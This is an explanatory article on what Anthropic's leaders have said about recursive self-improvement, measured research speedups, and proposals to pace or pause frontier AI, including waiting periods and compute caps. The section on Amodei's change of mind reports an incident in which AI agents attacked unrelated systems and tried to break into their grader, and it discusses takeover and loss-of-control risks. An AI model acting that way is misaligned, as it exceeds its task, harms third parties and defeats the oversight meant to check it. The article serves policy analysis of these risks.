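# What Anthropic's leaders have said about AI-driven AI research and slowing down

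## What is AI-driven AI research, and what decision do Anthropic's leaders say it forces?

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. It builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and its leaders regularly warn about what such systems could do. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and Jared Kaplan its chief scientist. Jack Clark, a co-founder and former journalist, writes a newsletter on AI research. All three have written or spoken about the prospect of AI systems taking over the work of designing better AI systems.

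AI-driven AI research is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In the broad sense, RSI means using AI models, to any degree, to improve the next generation of AI models. In a modest case, an engineer asks a chatbot for a script that filters junk out of training data, then checks the script and runs it. With more automation, an AI agent (a model that can run programs and work through many steps by itself) carries out an experiment that a researcher designed. With still more, agents design the experiments and people only choose the problem. In full RSI, the most extreme case, an AI builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding.

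Even within Anthropic, the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is used in different ways. In May 2026 the company's research agenda described AI that helps to speed up AI research, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called recursive self-improvement. A month later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro used the term for a system that can design and develop its successor on its own. A claim that RSI has begun can therefore be true in the broad sense and false in the narrow one. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

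### How the loop could speed up

Suppose a company's current model lets its researchers test ideas twice as quickly. They find better training methods sooner, so the next model is more capable than it would have been. That model is a better research assistant, so the following round goes faster still. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and testing ideas takes computing power, which a better assistant cannot supply. The loop accelerates only if each new model adds more research speed than the growing difficulty takes away.

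Human oversight could fall behind as AI speeds up the rest of research. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If machines did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at the old speed, the whole would run only ten times faster. Much of the work left to people is checking. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code. The faster everything else runs, the more a company gains by reducing human checks. Favaro and Clark also worry about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Today's models misbehave on rare occasions, and if models build their successors, those faults could become more frequent and less understood with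 each generation.

### What Amodei expected in 2024

Amodei's best-known account of where this might lead, the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is optimistic. It describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026. Such AI would direct research and invent methods as well as analyze data, and he guessed that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. The advances he listed were the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He was less confident about poverty, and he saw no reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, so the essay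 also proposes a strategy for keeping democracies ahead of autocracies.

The biology forecast depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or editing cells, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but it took 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used this way. Amodei concluded that talent is the scarce input, and that AI could multiply the rate of discovery by ten or more.

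Amodei rejected the idea of a world transformed in seconds or days. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data, so physicists, however clever they are, cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits also slow progress. He was therefore "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year. He added that the pace he did expect was probably close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

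The essay mentions AI that builds better AI in only one footnote. Amodei thought it would probably happen, but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect. Those limits are much tighter in biology, where a drug trial has to wait for patients, than in AI research, where a test of a new training method has to wait for chips and running time. Favaro and Clark made a similar distinction in 2026, when they wrote that bottlenecks would set the pace most people feel "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute." Amodei's list of limits is a good argument against an overnight cure for aging, but a weaker one against rapid improvement in the models themselves.

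### Kaplan's "ultimate risk"

A year later, *'Ultimate risk': AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control* (Booth, 2025), published in the Guardian on December 2, reported that Kaplan expected humanity to have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called this the "ultimate risk" because an AI about as smart as its makers would build a smarter one, which would then help build one smarter still, and nobody can know beforehand where that process ends. Kaplan said that alignment work had gone well so far. He was optimistic about it up to roughly the level of human intelligence, but much less sure beyond that.

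If it went well, Kaplan hoped for faster biomedical research, better health and cybersecurity, higher productivity and more free time. One danger he described was that people could lose control, no longer knowing what the AIs were doing or whether they would still have any say over their own lives. Another was that someone could use an obedient AI, far better at science than any human, to seize power. Kaplan did not want AI companies to decide alone. He urged governments and society to take part, and wanted policymakers to understand where the technology was heading before some shock forced them to.

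### The evidence from inside the company

Anyone who wants to take part in that decision needs to know how far along the process is, and the AI companies have the best evidence. Favaro and Clark released some of Anthropic's evidence in June 2026. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

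Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," since it measures quantity over quality. A model may write 200 lines where a careful engineer would write 50, and a change that makes a training method work may take only five. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic did not save four years of labor, because nobody was going to do it.

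Surveying staff also has problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Favaro and Clark suspect the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

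The experiments are more informative, because each one isolates a piece of research work:

- **Speeding up code.** Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The size of the gain depends on how much slack the starting code has, so 52x does not carry over to real training runs.
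- **Running a whole project.** Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.
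- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

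Claude does best, then, when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the result. Its judgment is improving, but the 64% figure comes from moments that Anthropic picked because the human had room to do better. Favaro and Clark accept that a large gap remains in choosing goals, but they argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this.

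They describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either because more computing power and data don't produce judgment or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely, since no ability they can measure has leveled off yet. In the second, the gains keep compounding while people still set the direction and judge the results. They believe the evidence points to this one. In the third, AI systems reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and people mostly oversee a "virtual lab" whose pace depends on computing power. Because of this third possibility, they want the world to have the option to slow down or pause.

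The essay gives no date for full RSI; its timeline marks the stage "20XX?". Clark had been more specific in a personal forecast, which is not a company position. In May 2026, as Axios reported, he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

### METR's outside estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside measurement so far. From August to October 2026, a small METR team had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer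 to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On that index, Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the extra pace and not all progress. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

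Outsiders cannot check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research labor, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten once she allows for ideas getting harder to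 find. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same steps give a labor speedup of only about 2.5, and with the high figure of 3 they give 25. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, arguing that a 40-fold speedup in labor would far more than double the pace.

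### One decision or many?

Kaplan described a choice that humanity makes at some point between 2027 and 2030, but Anthropic's and METR's measurements look more like a gradual acceleration. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable, includes a threshold for this acceleration: progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a private version of that report the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. By November Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed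 the threshold, while the company wrote in its own securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The decision may therefore arrive as a dispute over a small difference in the estimated speedup, with most of the data unavailable to the public.

Kaplan's picture fits the end of the process better. A company could knowingly choose whether to let a model set the research direction and train its successor without anyone signing off. That was not yet a realistic option by October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working alone could not yet make a major contribution to the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers saw "signs of life." But each step toward that point is a small, sensible delegation, and Anthropic's staff already make such choices every week. Governments and the public can share in the decision, as Kaplan wanted, only if somebody sets the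 stopping point before the company reaches it.

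## Why did Amodei argue against slowing down, and what changed?

Until September 2026, Amodei thought a deliberate slowdown was close to impossible. That January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." By September he was writing that AI companies had to slow down, though he kept most of his earlier reasoning, including on China.

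### The argument for staying in front

Amodei's case is spread over several essays and interviews. It comes to four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI. The recipe is simple enough that if one company holds back, others get there nearly as fast. If every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on.
2. Authoritarian states must not get there first, because they could use it to dominate other countries and to repress their own people with little hope of reversal.
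3. The benefits, above all in medicine, are too large to give up.
4. Developers who take enough care can build it safely.

He concludes that careful developers in democratic countries should build powerful AI and stay ahead.

RSI makes the second premise more important, because the leader may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. Fast RSI is therefore a reason both to be careful and to avoid coming second.

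*Machines of Loving Grace* turned this into a strategy in October 2024. Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition, which he called an "entente," to scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Autocracies would then have a reason to stop competing.

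In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to US models in some respects at a lower cost. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and some people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, so a model that costs $100 million one year costs about $25 million the next. By his estimate, DeepSeek had roughly matched US models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a cost in line with that trend. He argued that companies put the savings into training better models and spend as much as before, or more, so whoever has more chips still gets the better model, however efficient everyone becomes.

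Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they could perhaps use it to make their temporary lead permanent. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it very hard to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

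In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei feared that an autocracy with powerful AI could run armies of autonomous drones, read all of the world's electronic communications and tailor propaganda to each citizen. He doubted that nuclear weapons would reliably deter such a state, and thought that only comparably powerful AI could defend against it. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called this a simplistic view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. Amodei does rank democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and includes AI companies further down the list. But he still wants to arm democracies, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist the autocracies.

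### How export controls buy time

Being careful takes time, which makes it harder to stay ahead. Amodei supports export controls as a way to ease that conflict. In early 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him how he had come to support AI races after long warning about them. Amodei replied that the worst case was a race in which the US and China were level, because neither could slow down without falling behind. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but only holding its rival back leaves more time for safety. If the US were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe.

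A year later he described the lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Competition between US companies need not use up this buffer, because one law can bind them all, while no such law binds the US and China. But he said that denying China chips could slow it for a few years at most, since it would eventually make its own.

Anthropic's official position is similar. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lagged only in computing power. The company's May 2026 paper on the competition, *2028*, also treats access to chips as the most important factor.

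The lead turned out to be much shorter than two years. In November 2026, Amodei estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) had reported similar estimates in June of how soon China would match the newest US models. If the US used a quarter of its lead for caution, the same share as in Amodei's two-year example, it would gain only six weeks to three months. Using the whole lead would gain 6 to 12 months but leave the US level with China, the position Amodei most wants to avoid.

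That calculation assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's, but to some extent it does. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese companies stay close behind partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the US lead might last longer than calculated. But a rival that had started to automate its own research would catch up sooner.

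Distillation may also help explain why the US lead in models is so much smaller than its lead in chips. In November 2025, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total computing power at ten times China's, and growing. Yet US models are only months ahead, which suggests that the US won't gain much time from chip controls alone. Amodei now also wants action against distillation and better security at AI companies.

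### What changed in September 2026

The change came in stages. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls had felt like all that was possible, but were not enough. He thought the evidence had since become undeniable, and pointed to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in software. In August, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for the tools to pace automated AI research deliberately. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

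*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which Amodei published on September 12, calls on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei writes that he did not support slowing down in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying them for alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave. He now believes that even one or two extra years, if companies used them for alignment work, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

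This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but a slowdown has other purposes too. Governments need years to write laws, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries, and they could have started in 2023 without a capable model to study. Amodei himself says more time for public deliberation is good.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of RSI. Left unchecked, he wrote, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

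The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents, and he urged every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

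The first reason was less new than the second. In January, Amodei had already written that the feedback loop was running and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. At the time he still favored limited rules, and said that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger." In 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that people who wanted a pause should start by finding such evidence. The incident was the kind of evidence he had asked for, although it showed bad behavior more clearly than great danger. The case for great danger rests on his forecast of what similar agents could do a year later, which is much harder to check.

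### What stayed the same

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, called the September essay a reversal, and it did reverse Amodei's position on slowing down. In January he had allowed for only a "slight moderation," made possible by holding China back. But pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't halt training or technical progress. In Part 2, published on November 30, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons had not changed. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. He also still wants export controls, alongside talks with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

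A week later, Amodei added on social media that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone, but that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He called the chances of such a pause "very low" but said "we should try," according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he doubted such a pause would last and preferred a wider set of measures to slow AI worldwide.

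This condition shows that fear of falling behind China is the main thing keeping Amodei from supporting a pause. He would accept a global pause but not an American one, even though a global pause would delay the benefits of AI just as much and would be just as unnecessary if careful companies can build AI safely.

### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

If so much depends on China, it matters whether Amodei's own arguments make China race harder. In *The Race to What?*, a response to the September essay, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the race could produce the conflict it is meant to prevent. Americans see a large US lead as a safety margin, but Beijing could see it as a reason to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead becomes permanent.

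Bauschard also says that Amodei never specifies what a lead consists of. The US might have the best model while China has more robots, factories and working AI systems, and a slightly better model does not by itself win a war. Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that advanced AI could escape human control and his assumption that the same AI would obey the Chinese government.

Tegmark similarly argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy was fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. Mowshowitz (2026) applies the objection to Anthropic itself in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the company's push toward more powerful AI leads other companies to race as well.

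Amodei accepts part of this last point. In Part 2 he wrote that his "race to the top," in which a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to copy them, works best when that company is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On China, he answers that the race doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. He told ChinaTalk that two rival powers would compete by default over a technology with so much economic and military value, and that a wide US lead would at least let one of them be careful. He has also written that he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

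This explains why a lead would let the US slow down, but not why China would accept being behind. The more convincingly Amodei argues that the first country to build powerful AI could dominate the rest, the more reason Chinese leaders have to hurry, and a promise to share medicines does little to change that. Bauschard's scenario is also speculative, but Amodei's plan needs China to be restrained or weak for years, and he has said much more about how to weaken China than about how to encourage its restraint.

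### The case for pausing now

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei's plan doesn't allow enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than humans. The US lead is much shorter than that, so the US probably needs an agreement with China.

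Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. US companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the US looked for ways to slow China down.

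The US lead over China is also too short for Amodei's plan. He wants one or two extra years for alignment work, and the US is at most about one year ahead. He expects to make up the difference by slowing China. 정 (2026), *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, reports that Amodei said in his December post that measures such as chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security at AI companies could gain at least one to two years. Amodei also thought China might slow down on its own, because AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

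The main risk in Lifland's plan is that the US would lose its lead over China by pausing during talks. If negotiations took a year and then collapsed, the US could be level with China or behind. Amodei has long doubted that such talks would work. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he supported dialogue with China but found it hard to imagine either side slowing significantly. He told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest in earlier US approaches on AI safety. But those approaches came before the events that changed his own mind, and the US had not offered to stop first, so nobody knows how China would respond to an actual American pause.

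The choice between the two plans depends largely on how long alignment will take. Tighter controls on chips and distillation might provide enough time if it takes one or two years. If Lifland is right that it will take many years, the controls cannot provide enough, because Amodei himself thinks that denying China chips will hold it back for only a few years.

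## What slowdown does Amodei propose, and how much time would it buy?

In June 2026, Amodei wanted the US government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. By November, he also wanted limits on what AI companies may do with new models internally.

### From blocking releases to coordination

Until June 2026, Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private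 organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If they found any of these risks unacceptable, the government could block the model's deployment.

Blocking releases does little to slow RSI, because a company can use a model for its own research without ever selling it. In September, Amodei proposed three steps that go further, though not necessarily in this order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts, such as METR's, roughly the access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
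2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder because rivals cannot simply agree to slow down. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. US competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output or delay products, because such deals usually hurt customers. A court could apply the same rule to AI companies that agreed to hold back better models, even if they did so for safety. The government could exempt such agreements or make them unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company.

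The White House has supported part of the plan. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, as Amodei noted in November. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. But evaluators only make a limit easier to check once someone has set it.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay outlines a possible US law. Amodei thinks it should have at least five elements:

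1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models as well.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to accept them.
4. **A speed limit to prevent full RSI.** Companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one.
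5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government's power to block models would now cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports this but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments.

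In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that the federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied with it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### How the waiting period would work

The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei wanted to draw a line somewhere between ordinary uses of AI in research and full RSI, which he thinks no company should attempt. He proposed an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

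The ban covers only one use of the new model. The company could still test it, use it for safety work or sell it. Researchers could also keep improving the next model with help from older ones. Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1 and has to wait 60 days. In March the new model could search the company's software for security flaws, but it could not help design better training methods until April 30.

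Amodei's wording leaves some difficult questions to whoever writes the rules. They would have to decide how much more capable a model must be before the wait applies, and when training ends, since companies save many versions of a model along the way. They would also have to decide which jobs count as improving capabilities, because some work, such as speeding up a slow piece of software, might help both safety research and the next training run.

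annawang (2026) gave one detailed answer earlier in November, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing for a set period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete this period. This is stricter than Amodei's ban, and probably easier to enforce, because the auditor doesn't have to work out the purpose of each research task.

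Under annawang's rule, developers could continue training during the wait. If the wait blocked training too, they would have a reason to save fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate in the meantime.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a "first small step." According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps it from immediately using a new model to develop the next.

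The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

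Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times reported that the delay helped free people for this. The reassigned staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also put off full internal use of one frontier model, and paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its filters against misuse. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse, but does not by itself slow the company's research.

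### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI could take over AI research and then speed it up. Lifland used it to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can therefore fully automate their work. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

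| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind the new one.

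Suppose AI models double their usefulness as researchers every six months. A two-month-old model is then about 80% as useful as the newest one, so a two-month wait reduces AI's contribution by about a fifth. If usefulness doubles every two months instead, the same wait reduces it by half. The waiting period therefore has a larger effect as the loop speeds up, as Amodei intends. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. This is also why the delays in the table grow from one milestone to the next.

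Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay gains much less time, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic did not stop its other research and development. Researchers can keep improving their methods from November to January. The run that starts in January can use those improvements, so the resulting model should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, which makes up for part of the lost time. The chips set aside for pretraining can also do other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway.

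Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from a better model. The estimated loss of two to three days is about 5 to 7% of six weeks, so by that estimate the delay slows progress slightly rather than stopping it. A 14-day wait slows progress more because it applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining once.

All of these figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide ranges, and Gould and Bostock's aren't an independent check on his, since they come from the same model. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. But for the 60-to-90-day wait, he generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could make many small improvements without triggering it.

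The time gained also depends on whether rivals delay. If Anthropic alone delays by four weeks and a rival is two weeks behind, the first dangerous model arrives only two weeks later than it otherwise would.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. The agency's power to lengthen the wait could help. If the delay to superintelligence kept growing in proportion to the wait, a wait of nearly six months would add a year. The wait would probably need to be longer, because going from 14 to 60 days more than quadruples the wait but only about triples the delay.

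### Häggström's objection

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from improving itself and taking control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, less than three months.

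Häggström assumes, in Amodei's favor, that no research happens during the waits and that six generations remain, though he thinks six may be far too many. The AI Futures Project's model allows for research during the waits and gives a delay of 37 days, less than half of Häggström's total. Multiplying a 60-to-90-day wait by six generations would give a delay of 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei wants, but the model gives only about four months for a 60-day wait.

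A 14-day delay will not give researchers much time to solve alignment, though Amodei could answer that he never offered it as the whole plan. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, calls the trial's effect "non-negligible" if it continues, and thinks it is good practice. Anthropic can use the trial to learn which research tasks the rule disrupts and how staff decide what it covers, and a regulator will need to know both.

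Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days is a sensible start, but Anthropic will not wait that long unless its competitors do. That condition is what Häggström mainly objects to, and his objection does not depend on the arithmetic. He argues that someone who may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. That is really an argument for stopping altogether, so even a 90-day wait would not be enough.

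### Capping computing power instead

The AI Futures Project suggests slowing research another way, by limiting the computing power that companies spend on it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap of about 20%, it could use roughly half of its computing power for customers and nearly triple the share for safety and other research. It would still earn money from its chips, which might make a cap easier to accept than a halt.

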